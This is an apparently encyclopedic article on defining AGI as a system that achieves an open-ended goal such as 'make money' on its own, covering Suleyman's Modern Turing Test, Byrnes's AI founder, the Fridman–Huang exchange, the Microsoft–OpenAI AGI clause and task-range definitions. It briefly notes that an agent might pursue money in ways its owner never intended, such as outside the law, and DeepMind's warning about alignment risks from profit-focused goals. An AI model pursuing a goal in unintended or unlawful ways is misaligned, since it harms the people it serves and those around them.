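# Defining AGI as a system that can pursue an open-ended goal, such as making money, on its own

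## Background: AGI, agents and goals

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means artificial intelligence as general as a person's. Companies raise money to build it and some governments refer to it in their policies, but nobody has settled what "general" means. Many definitions are based on how many kinds of task a system can do and how well it does them. Under another, which could be called the open-goal definition, a system is AGI if a person can give it an open-ended goal, such as "make money", and it achieves that goal on its own. An open-ended goal specifies a result but not the steps, the methods or even the line of work.

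Few people have formally defined AGI this way. The best-known similar idea is the Modern Turing Test, a money-making challenge that the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed in 2023. He meant it to detect something short of AGI.

### Where the term came from

The earliest reported use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. *Nanotechnology and International Security* warns that new manufacturing methods and advanced AI could set off an arms race. It defines advanced AGI as systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind, from managing a mine to planning a battle. The definition depends on which human jobs a system could take over, whether or not it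 is conscious, and leaves open who would set its goals.

The phrase spread largely through a book rather than the paper. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Peter Voss, who founded a company to build such a system, said in an interview for Intel, however, that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the title together. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

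The new term contrasted with narrow AI, meaning systems that people build for one kind of problem. The standard example was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the champion Garry Kasparov and could do nothing else of note. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes "AGI" as an attempt by frustrated researchers to return to the field's original aim. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, heard it as a put-down of everyone else, and points out that work on "narrow" problems such as games later helped the whole field. Goertzel disliked the older label "strong AI" because it implied that existing systems were "weak", and because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a separate question, whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

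In the interview that Muehlhauser (2013) published as *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel also said that a main goal had been to make it easier to attract money and collaborators for his own projects. A workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, followed in 2006, and the first full conference took place in Memphis in 2008. Goertzel kept the meetings neutral about methods so that logicians and brain modelers could both take part. He found that many researchers had been hiding an interest in the subject because they feared for their reputations.

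### Why no definition won

Goertzel himself had doubts about the words "general" and "intelligence". No real system is completely general, since each will be better at some problems than at others. "Intelligence" was even more problematic, as Legg and a colleague had collected more than 70 definitions of it.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects the obvious definition of AGI, "human-level" intelligence, arguing that "human" is not a fixed standard. People differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way to combine the scores. This objection requires mathematical precision, which many workable standards, such as a driving test, lack. Still, it explains how two people can both use "human-level" as their standard and disagree about whether the same machine meets it.

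People also confuse how general a system is with how intelligent it is, two properties that Musser separates in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, which produce text after training on enormous amounts of it, were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google concludes that AGI arrived with those models, because the range of things people could ask of them had become open-ended. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system would learn far more from far less reading. The two can agree on what the models can do and still disagree about which property "AGI" should refer to.

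Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, makes the same point about formal proposals. Some measure performance across tasks, some compare a system with a psychological profile of an educated adult, and some measure how efficiently it learns a new skill. These proposals measure different things, so more test results cannot reconcile them. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. The claim held only under the family based on performance. Under the family that defines AGI by its economic effects, it could not be judged without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones worked alone in choosing and scoring the definitions, so the exercise is a useful illustration more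 than a finding.

Meanwhile, the meaning of AGI has changed. Machines continued to struggle with physical tasks such as opening doors and doing laundry, and Mitchell says that common definitions then dropped the physical world, until AGI came to mean what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Commercial interests have also shaped the term, since many definitions come from the companies that build the systems. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that each company's definition tends to become tied to the features of its own best model. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists at all, in people or machines. She says that different abilities can work against each other. For example, young children learn fast and flexibly but are poor long-term planners.

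One objection to the open-goal definition is that AGI need not involve agency, the capacity to act toward a goal. Interconnects' *AGI is what you want it to be* argues this on the grounds that the words "artificial general intelligence" refer only to a general level of capability. The essay also asks whether running a language model in a loop on a task would make it autonomous. It rejects the idea that a loop could turn a powerful model into AGI, though whether that is fair depends on what the loop does.

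### How a language model becomes an agent

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. If someone asks it how to sell a teapot, it can write advice but can't sell the teapot itself. An agent is an AI system that repeatedly takes actions through tools, receives the results and chooses its next action. Programmers build one by connecting a language model to ordinary software that can carry out the model's requests.

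Suppose a potter asks an agent to sell fifty teapots online. The software sends the model the potter's instruction and a list of available tools: a web search, access to the potter's shop account, an image editor and a file for notes. The model responds with a request to search for the prices of similar teapots. The software runs the search, adds the results to the text so far and sends it all back to the model. Similar teapots cost between $35 and $60, so the model next requests that a listing be published at $48. The shop site rejects the listing because the photograph is too small. The software sends the error message to the model, which outputs a request to enlarge the photograph, and the second attempt to publish the listing works.

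Two days later the software runs the model again with new figures of ninety visits and no sales. The model now has to choose whether to lower the price, rewrite the description, improve the pictures or wait longer. The cycle continues until the model produces a final message, the software reaches a limit on steps or spending, or the potter stops it.

In the usual design, the model retains nothing between calls, so the software resends the record each time. A model can take in only so much text at once, so on a long job the agent has to work from summaries or its notes. If the notes omit the reason for the $48 price, the agent takes later steps without knowing it. Feedback also varies in quality. The agent learns immediately what was wrong with a rejected photograph, but two days without a sale might mean a bad price, a bad picture or a slow week.

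The Interconnects essay is right that the loop adds no knowledge to the model. But the loop lets the model change something and respond to the change, and without it nobody can test whether the model would recover from a rejected listing. The open-goal definition therefore applies to the whole system of model, software, tools and permissions. The same model might succeed with access to a payment account and fail without it, which is hard to reconcile with the view that intelligence is a property of the model alone.

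Commercial systems already work this way. OpenAI designed GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to operate inside other software rather than recommend what a person should do next. In a video demonstration described in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), the model formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it also searched for food and booked a tennis court.

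### Tasks, projects and open-ended goals

An agent can receive instructions that leave it very little to decide, or almost everything. The potter could ask for any of these:

| Instruction | What the potter has settled | What the system must decide | When the work ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task: "Write this advertisement" | The product, the purpose and the format | Wording, emphasis and tone | When the potter accepts the text |
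| Project: "Run this campaign" | The product, the budget, the dates and the aim | Which advertisements to run and where, how to divide the budget, what to change as results arrive | On the closing date, or when the budget runs out |
| Open-ended goal: "Make money" | The desired result, and perhaps a starting sum | What business to be in, whom to serve, what to buy, which risks to take, when to give up on a plan | At no obvious point |

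A project requires coordination over time, which a single advertisement does not. An agent told to "make money" must also choose the problem, because the instruction no longer mentions teapots. The agent could sell them, but it could also write software for other potters, trade shares or leave the money in a savings account, and it would have to compare these options before trying any of them. It would also have to supply limits that the potter never mentioned, such as staying within the law and keeping the shop's good name, which a human assistant would assume. Even five dollars would meet the literal instruction, so the agent must also work out how much would satisfy the potter.

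A task can be difficult without being open-ended. OpenAI's examples for Astra, as Fried lists them, include laying out a printed circuit board, building a 3D city scene and drafting a tax return from a wage statement. Most people would struggle with the circuit board, but in every case somebody else has chosen the problem and specified the product. A child who sets up a lemonade stand to earn pocket money is pursuing a far more open-ended goal with basic skills. High scores on hard tasks are therefore weak evidence that a system can pursue an open-ended goal, although skills still matter, since an agent that cannot write a decent advertisement will have little success as a merchant.

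These categories differ by degree. "Make money by selling teapots" falls between a project and an open-ended goal, and so does "make money with this $500 and this shop account". Anyone who tests a real system will impose such limits, if only for legal reasons, and each limit removes a decision the system would otherwise make. A report that an AI "made money on its own" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which decisions people had already made for the AI.

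### Why the wording matters

AGI forecasts differ by decades depending on how AGI is defined. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116. Sarma and colleagues define AGI by "measurable task performance rather than autonomous goal-pursuit", so the dates they cite do not directly apply to the open-goal definition.

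For several years, a great deal of money also depended on the definition of AGI. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft, which gave both companies a stake in what counted as AGI. OpenAI's charter spoke of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which was too vague to settle a commercial dispute. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts a press report from December 2024 that the companies had privately adopted a financial test: AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. This test also involves making money, but it does not require a system to do so on its own. Profits of that size could come from a product that people design, sell and maintain, without the system ever choosing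 a goal or a plan.

The partners later changed the procedure. Microsoft (2025) announced in October of that year that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one. Six months later Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer has any effect.

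Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all the definitions of AGI at once. Aguilera Briones adds that whoever sets the working definition also determines when someone can announce that AGI has arrived, which affects company valuations and public policy. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left users to judge whether Astra qualified. When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he answered that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached to it and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

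## The definition and its versions

"Make money" is too vague to serve as a test. Suppose a potter gives an agent $500 and a month later finds $520 in the account. The agent has made money, but the potter may have hoped for more, may have done half the work, and doesn't know whether the agent could do it again. Before testing whether a system meets the open-goal definition, someone has to set the goal, the starting money, the time allowed, the system's access, the human help allowed, the level of success required and how reliably the system must reach it.

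### The seven conditions

The goal needs careful wording because money "made" can mean sales, profit or the final balance. A shop can have large sales while losing money on every order. If the wording also restricts the system to one line of business, the system no longer decides which business to pursue.

The stake is the money that the system starts with. If it is too small, some plans are impossible, since many factories won't accept an order for ten teapots. Too large a stake makes the job trivial, because $10 million in a savings account at 4 percent earns $400,000 a year without any business decisions. A distant deadline has a similar effect, because it gives ordinary investments more time to grow.

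Access covers the system's accounts, web connection and tools. Banks and marketplaces deal with people and registered companies, so an agent needs somebody to hold its accounts. If it takes over a shop with thousands of loyal customers, much of the work has already been done, which makes it harder to judge what the system achieved on its own. Human help causes the same problem. A person might only click to approve each payment, or might have picked the product, in which case that person deserves some of the credit. Hiring people is different, because a human founder also pays lawyers and designers and still gets credit for the business.

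The level of success can be a sum of money, a comparison with a skilled person or a rank among competitors. Reliability is the share of attempts in which the system reaches that level, and a single success is weak evidence that this share is high. A system that succeeds half the time has about a 3 percent chance of succeeding five times in a row, so five straight successes are barely enough to conclude that a system succeeds more often than not.

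Under the full definition, a system is AGI if it reaches a specified level of success in at least a specified share of its attempts, given a particular goal, stake, deadline, and set of accounts and tools, and no more than a specified amount of human help. Changing any of these seven conditions can turn a pass into a failure for the same system.

### The Modern Turing Test

In 1950 the computer scientist Alan Turing proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if judges who exchanged typed messages with it could not tell that it was a machine. By 2023 language models could arguably pass this test, but Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of the AI company DeepMind, thought people had learned little from this about what the models could achieve. Suleyman (2023) proposed a replacement, the Modern Turing Test, in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*.

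The AI would be told to make $1 million "on a retail web platform in a few months" from an initial investment of $100,000. Suleyman expected the work to include designing products, dealing with manufacturers and shippers, negotiating contracts and running marketing campaigns. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated*, which describes the version in his book *The Coming Wave*, adds that the AI would have to come up with an original product idea. The system chooses what to sell, but Suleyman has already decided that it will be an online retailer, so the instruction falls somewhere between a project and an open-ended goal.

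"Make $1 million" has at least three readings. If it refers to sales, an agent could pass without making a profit by spending the $100,000 on goods, selling them all at cost, and doing this ten times. If it refers to the final balance, the agent has to gain $900,000. If it refers to profit, the agent must finish with $1.1 million. Fortune's paraphrase, in which the AI turns the $100,000 into $1 million, suggests the final balance.

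Suleyman wanted "minimal oversight". A person would still have to "approve various points, open a bank account, actually sign on the dotted line", while the AI did all the work. The bank account and signature are legal formalities, but the approvals could involve much more. A reviewer who rejects four bad product ideas and accepts the fifth has contributed business judgment, and Suleyman doesn't limit how often that may happen. He also describes a passing system working inside a company with a small team of human managers who would "oversee, double-check, implement", which sounds like more help than a few signatures.

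He wanted the test to show what a machine could do, and was explicit that it was not meant to settle whether the machine is intelligent "as such". He called a system that passed the test artificial capable intelligence (ACI), not AGI. ACI was a stage between the AI of 2023 and AGI, which he regarded as still speculative. He thought that public debate had focused on those two extremes and was overlooking ACI, which he expected to disrupt the economy first.

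Yet Suleyman's description of ACI is very close to the open-goal definition. He wrote that passing the test would mean AI systems could help win elections, run infrastructure and "directly achieve aims of any kind for any person or organization". Someone who holds the open-goal definition would call that AGI, so the disagreement here is largely about the label. It is harder to accept that passing the test would show such broad ability. An agent that has made a fortune from garden lights has shown that it can run an online shop, but not that it could help win an election. Suleyman's reason for generalizing is that most economic activity passes through screens that an AI could use. That is a good argument that such a system would have access to other kinds of work, but it doesn't show that the system would do them well.

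He also wanted a public discussion, and probably a pause, before anyone used such a system, although he thought the technology might be as little as two years away.

By January 2026 Suleyman was running Microsoft's AI division and had reworded the test. Agarwal (2026), in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, quotes him asking whether an agent could "take $100,000 and legally turn it into $1 million". Suleyman still placed ACI on the way to AGI. The word "legally" is an improvement, since nothing in the 2023 instruction ruled out selling counterfeits. But the question as Agarwal quotes it omits the retail platform and the deadline. The goal is more open without the platform, because the agent could write software or trade shares. It is also much easier without a deadline, at least for a patient investor, since $100,000 grows to $1 million in about 34 years at 7 percent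 a year.

In a 2024 conference speech reported by Analytics India Magazine, Nina Schick, an expert on generative AI who founded Tamang Ventures, described a version in which the AI has six months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. The deadline matters a great deal, because to meet it the agent would have to increase its money by an average of about 47 percent a month.

### A founder that anyone could copy

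Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AGI safety, gave a similar example in March 2024, in a short set of questions and answers for people who expected future AI to be much like ChatGPT, only better. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Byrnes (2024) reserves the term AGI for something far more consequential, closer to the arrival of a new intelligent species. He said that no such AI existed yet. When an imagined reader doubts that anybody would want such a thing, Byrnes describes an AI that is given seed capital and asked to found a company, and does so as skillfully as the most competent and experienced remote-only human chief executive. Its owner could run millions of copies at once, each for $0.10 an hour.

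At that price, a copy working nonstop would cost $876 a year, and a million copies would cost $100,000 an hour, which is Suleyman's entire stake. The example is convincing evidence that there would be demand, which is all Byrnes needed to show.

A test based on skill has an advantage over one based on a fixed sum of money, because good founders often fail when a competitor gets there first or the economy turns. It also allows for competition among copies of the AI. If a million excellent founders all started companies in the same week, they would compete for the same customers, and many would lose money despite their skill. But skill is hard to observe. An evaluator would need to compare many companies founded by the AI with many founded by people of that caliber under similar conditions, and there are very few such people. The "remote-only" condition at least makes the comparison fair, since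 it excludes handshakes and factory visits for both sides.

In the same piece, Byrnes expects future algorithms to do everything human brains can do, including inventing new science and technology from scratch and operating robots by remote control after very little practice. An AI that could found companies brilliantly but do neither of these things would fall short of his idea of AGI.

One reader objected to the sharp contrast between today's AI and a new species, arguing that agency comes in degrees and that the point at which a language model stops being a tool and becomes an agent is subjective. The seven conditions support this, since an evaluator can tighten or relax most of them gradually. Any pass mark for the open-goal definition will therefore be partly a convention, which is tolerable as long as people state the mark before the trial and don't adjust it afterward.

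### A company worth a billion dollars

Lex Fridman came closest to stating the open-goal definition outright. He was interviewing Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2026 (*Transcript for Jensen Huang*). Fridman suggested, as a "ridiculous definition perhaps", that AGI is an AI system able to do essentially Huang's job, to "start, grow, and run a successful technology company". When Huang asked whether it had to be a good company, Fridman said that it had to be worth more than a billion dollars, and that the AI would have to innovate, find customers, sell to them and build a team of "some agents, some humans". He asked whether this was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away.

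"I think it's now," Huang answered. "I think we've achieved AGI." He noted that the question didn't require the company to last: "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He said an AI agent might create a simple app that a few billion people pay 50 cents each to use, and the company might fold soon afterward. He added that many websites of the first internet boom were no more sophisticated than what an agent could already produce.

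Two billion users paying 50 cents each would bring in $1 billion. But Huang was describing sales, and Fridman had asked what the company was worth. Investors value a company largely by its expected future earnings, so they would pay little more than the cash in the bank for one that was about to close.

Huang's claim went further than his argument. When Fridman asked whether an AI system could really run such a company, Huang said that it was "possible", but he named no company that an AI had built. He mentioned people in China who were sending their agents out to find work and make money, but didn't say how much the agents earned. He also admitted that he could not have predicted which websites would succeed in the first boom. If success is that unpredictable, it matters a great deal how reliably a system can succeed. Suppose 100,000 agents each have an independent one in 100,000 chance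 of launching a hit. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent, and the lucky agent is no more capable than the rest. Huang's example might satisfy a definition that requires some AI to succeed once, but it would not satisfy one that requires a particular system to succeed most of the time.

A moment later Huang set a limit, saying that "the odds of 100,000 of those agents building NVIDIA is zero percent." Fridman had first asked for an AI that could do Huang's job, then made the question more precise by asking for one that could build a company worth over a billion dollars. Huang accepted that AI could meet the billion-dollar test, but not that it could do his job. He has run Nvidia for more than three decades, and making an app that briefly goes viral requires almost none of what he did in that time.

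*Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that few AI researchers would accept Fridman's definition. The definition is more specific than most because it includes a dollar figure, and narrower because building a business may not require every human cognitive skill.

### What each version leaves open

The table sets the versions against the seven conditions. "Open" marks whatever the wording does not settle.

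| Condition | Modern Turing Test, 2023 | Suleyman's rewording, 2026 | Byrnes's founder, 2024 | Fridman's company, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make money on a retail web platform | Make money legally, in any business | Found a company | Start, grow and run a technology company |
| Stake | $100,000 | $100,000 | Seed capital; amount open | Open |
| Time allowed | "A few months" | Open | Open | Open |
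| Access | A bank account that a person opens; other tools open | Open | Open, but remote work only | Open |
| Human help | Approvals and signatures; how many is open | Open | Open | The AI may include people in its team; other help open |
| Level of success | $1 million; whether sales, profit or balance is open | $1 million | The skill of the best remote-only chief executive | A value above $1 billion; for how long is open |
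| Reliability | Open | Open | Open | Open |

The last row is the most serious gap. Without a success rate, a supporter can cite one spectacular result and a skeptic can cite a hundred failures, and both can be right about the same system. Measuring a success rate would require repeated attempts. Five attempts at Suleyman's test would put $500,000 at risk, and building even one billion-dollar company takes years.

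Anyone who runs a real trial has to specify most of the details that the definition leaves open. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes another version, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI models choose their own business ideas and compete for the most profit. They have $1,000 per business, 77 hours and no human help.

Only Fridman offered his version as a definition of AGI. He half apologized for it and used it mainly to get a date from Huang, who had said that any timeline for AGI depends on the definition. Huang adopted it only to answer the question. Neither Suleyman nor Byrnes defined AGI this way. Suleyman's test was for a stage before AGI, and Byrnes was illustrating why people would want AGI.

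Some established definitions include part of the idea. Kahn quotes the definition in Goertzel's book, which includes "autonomous self-control" as well as the ability to solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, now defines it as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people typically can. Both definitions treat AGI as something that acts, which weakens the objection in the Interconnects essay that agency has no place in the concept. But success at one open-ended goal would not satisfy either definition, because both also require a range of abilities.

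### The Microsoft–OpenAI profit threshold

The $100 billion threshold that Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed on measures what a company could earn by selling AI, even AI that only answers questions. It doesn't test whether an AI can make money on its own, though people sometimes mention it as if it did. An agent that gained $900,000 each time it passed Suleyman's test would have to pass more than 111,000 times to reach $100 billion.

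The figure comes from OpenAI's financing. The press report that Willison quotes describes it as the maximum total profit that the company's earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that planning documents from early 2023, which became public in court in May 2026, set a target of $92 billion for Microsoft's return on its early investments. A threshold at that level makes sense as protection for an investor, because it would have kept Microsoft's rights to the technology in force until OpenAI's systems could pay the investors in full.

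As far as the public evidence shows, the companies' first contract, from 2019, did not define AGI by profit. The contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, a short news post, quotes its definition, which is almost word for word the one in OpenAI's charter. Kahn dates the profit clause to 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion.

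Accounts differ on how the two standards fitted together. Kahn describes the 2023 clause as simply defining AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* treats the profits as an addition to the charter's wording, so a system would have to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also be this lucrative. The report in Willison fits the stricter reading because, according to it, AGI would be achieved "only when" OpenAI's systems could produce the profits, which makes the profits necessary without making them sufficient. The report's phrase "ability to generate" also suggests that the companies could have declared AGI based on a forecast, before the money came in.

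AGI was still far off by any of these readings in March 2026, the month Huang declared that it had arrived. OpenAI had reportedly told investors that it took in $13 billion the previous year but still burned $8 billion in cash, and Kahn writes that it did not expect to break even until 2030.

The clause mattered because Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. In February 2026 the two companies said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it had not changed. On April 27 they announced new terms to replace the arrangement. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, though the license is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, but The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the AGI clause is gone, which agrees with Willison's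 reading, and that the license now runs to 2032 however far the technology advances.

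## How it differs from definitions by range of tasks

Task-range definitions of AGI depend on how many kinds of task a system can do, whereas the open-goal definition depends on whether it achieves a single broad goal. A system could therefore meet a task-range definition without ever choosing a line of business, or make a fortune while doing too few kinds of task to meet one. The two approaches overlap because a long enough list of jobs will include starting a company.

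### Definitions based on jobs

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in which programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *What is AGI?* (2013), he then relaxed the requirement so that machines would only need to be able to automate the jobs, whether or not any employer used them that way. One of his reasons was that many jobs would disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making had.

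To make the test precise, MIRI suggested listing the economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's license. No single person could pass a long list of these exams, but MIRI expected that an AGI could train itself to do so. The employment test is much broader than "make money", since a human founder can get rich while failing nearly every exam on the list. But it is easier in one respect, because the examiner sets every problem.

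A large enough bundle of narrow programs could pass every exam on a fixed list without being generally intelligent. MIRI illustrated this problem with an imaginary "Kludge AI" that combines many of the best narrow programs into one product. It would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most. MIRI denied that it would be generally intelligent, because it might not be able to apply what it learned in one field to another. For the goal "make money", a single narrow program might be enough.

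Researchers have also proposed single tasks that they thought would require a wide range of abilities. In the coffee test, a robot has to walk into an unfamiliar house and work out how to make coffee. In another, it has to enroll at a university and earn a degree. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* describes the coffee test as a special case of Nilsson's test. Suleyman's million-dollar challenge is a similar task, although he didn't offer it as a test for AGI.

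The definition in OpenAI's charter combines the two approaches. "Most economically valuable work" is a range of tasks, much like Nilsson's, while "highly autonomous" describes how independently the system works, as the open-goal definition does. A system has to meet both conditions, but the charter doesn't specify how much autonomy is enough. For example, an agent that decides which assignments to take is autonomous in a stronger sense than one that finishes a week-long assignment without help.

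OpenAI has not always included the word "autonomous" in its definition of AGI. In *The OpenAI Mission*, which explained the company's new legal structure, Brockman and Sutskever defined AGI as "automated systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Automated systems need not be autonomous; few people would call an automated car wash autonomous, for example. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers only to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work or autonomy. A system that was smarter than humans but only answered questions would meet that definition but not the charter's, which requires autonomy.

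### Definitions based on levels and test scores

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, proposed a framework called Levels of AGI. It grades a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard). Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel set out the thresholds in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). A "Competent" general system matches the median skilled adult on most tasks. An "Expert" reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo counts as a narrow Virtuoso, while the general systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging", the level below Competent.

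The version of this framework's table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) defines general as "a wide range of non-physical tasks", including learning new skills. The framework rates autonomy on a separate scale. Aguilera Briones points out that autonomy describes how people and the system interact and has no effect on the system's level of performance or generality. A company could therefore switch a model from adviser to agent without changing how close it is to AGI. Under the open-goal definition, the same model might qualify as AGI only after the switch.

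Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig hold that language models are already AGI. The DeepMind team objected that this view lacks any measure of how well the models perform, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google Deepmind*, which is why the team measures performance as well as range. The team also warned that focusing only on financial gain could create alignment risks, meaning that a system might pursue something other than what people intended.

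Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the framework has only two categories of generality, narrow and general. Their alternative, described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), has five levels based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. These levels would help classify an agent that can run an online shop. Such an agent writes advertisements, answers customers and keeps accounts, so it is much less narrow than AlphaGo, but it may be useless at chemistry.

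Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, measured abilities instead of jobs. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To find out which abilities such an adult has, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. Their scale has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percent:

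- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them accurately
- vision
- hearing
- speed

A system must score 100 percent to count as AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. That would seriously handicap an agent running a business, because it would have to rely on notes to remember what a supplier had promised months earlier.

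Planning is one of five parts of the reasoning category, so a system that couldn't plan at all could still score at least 90 percent. The scale also doesn't test whether a system can decide which problem to work on. Hendrycks and colleagues called their subject "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", left out specialized professional know-how, and did not offer the score as a direct predictor of automation.

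A more recent proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), builds on the DeepMind levels with its own list of human cognitive abilities. It argues that earlier efforts covered too few of these abilities and lacked robust comparisons with people. Better comparisons would make the scores more trustworthy, but the scores would still measure how well a system solves problems that someone else chose for it.

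### A formula for achieving goals

One older definition combines range with the pursuit of goals. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- *π* is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
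- *μ* is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward that the agent might receive next.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*, with *π* above and *μ* below, is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. It lies between 0 and 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
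- 2 to the power of −*K*(*μ*) is the weight that the environment receives. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means that the results for all the environments are added together, and Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

If one environment takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 20, their weights are 1/1,024 and about 1/1,000,000. Earning half the possible reward in the simple environment then adds 512 times as much to an agent's score as earning all of it in the complex one.

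A system can learn its goal from rewards, without anyone explaining it. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps the coins after each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one head. If they are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

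"Make money" fits the same framework. The agent observes messages, prices and sales figures, responds with orders and payments, and receives a reward that depends on its bank balance. But this is one goal in one environment, while the formula covers infinitely many environments and gives less weight to more complex ones. The real economy is extremely complex. If its shortest description took a million bits, perfect success at making money would add at most 2 to the power of −1,000,000 to the agent's score, a negligible amount.

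For the same reason, Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue to score very low. They rank it below a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because that program can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. An agent that could only make money would also rank below the learning program. An agent that made money because it was good at learning in general would score well, but almost all of its score would come from other environments.

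The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this way of weighting the environments. The objection is reasonable, at least for anyone interested in economic ability, who has little reason to give coin games so much more weight than markets.

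An agent's bank balance is also much easier to check than its true score under the formula, which nobody can compute because no program can calculate *K* exactly for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that building a practical test from the formula "is not straightforward".

The formula also ignores how much computation an agent needs. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, but it would have to consider every possible future before each action. Goertzel's informal definition, which MIRI quotes, avoids this problem by specifying "limited computational resources". A test of profit can also take computation into account if the agent has to pay for its own computing, because an agent that spends $2 million on computing to earn $1 million has lost money.

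### Four systems compared

The differences are easier to see with four imaginary systems:

- The adviser has expert knowledge of almost every field and answers any question, but takes no other action.
- The trading program reliably turns $100,000 into $1 million on one stock exchange and can't do anything else.
- The contractor is an agent that does any job it is given better than most professionals. It can't judge which jobs are worth doing.
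- The founder can do everything the contractor can. If someone gives it money and tells it to make more, it also finds a promising business and makes it profitable.

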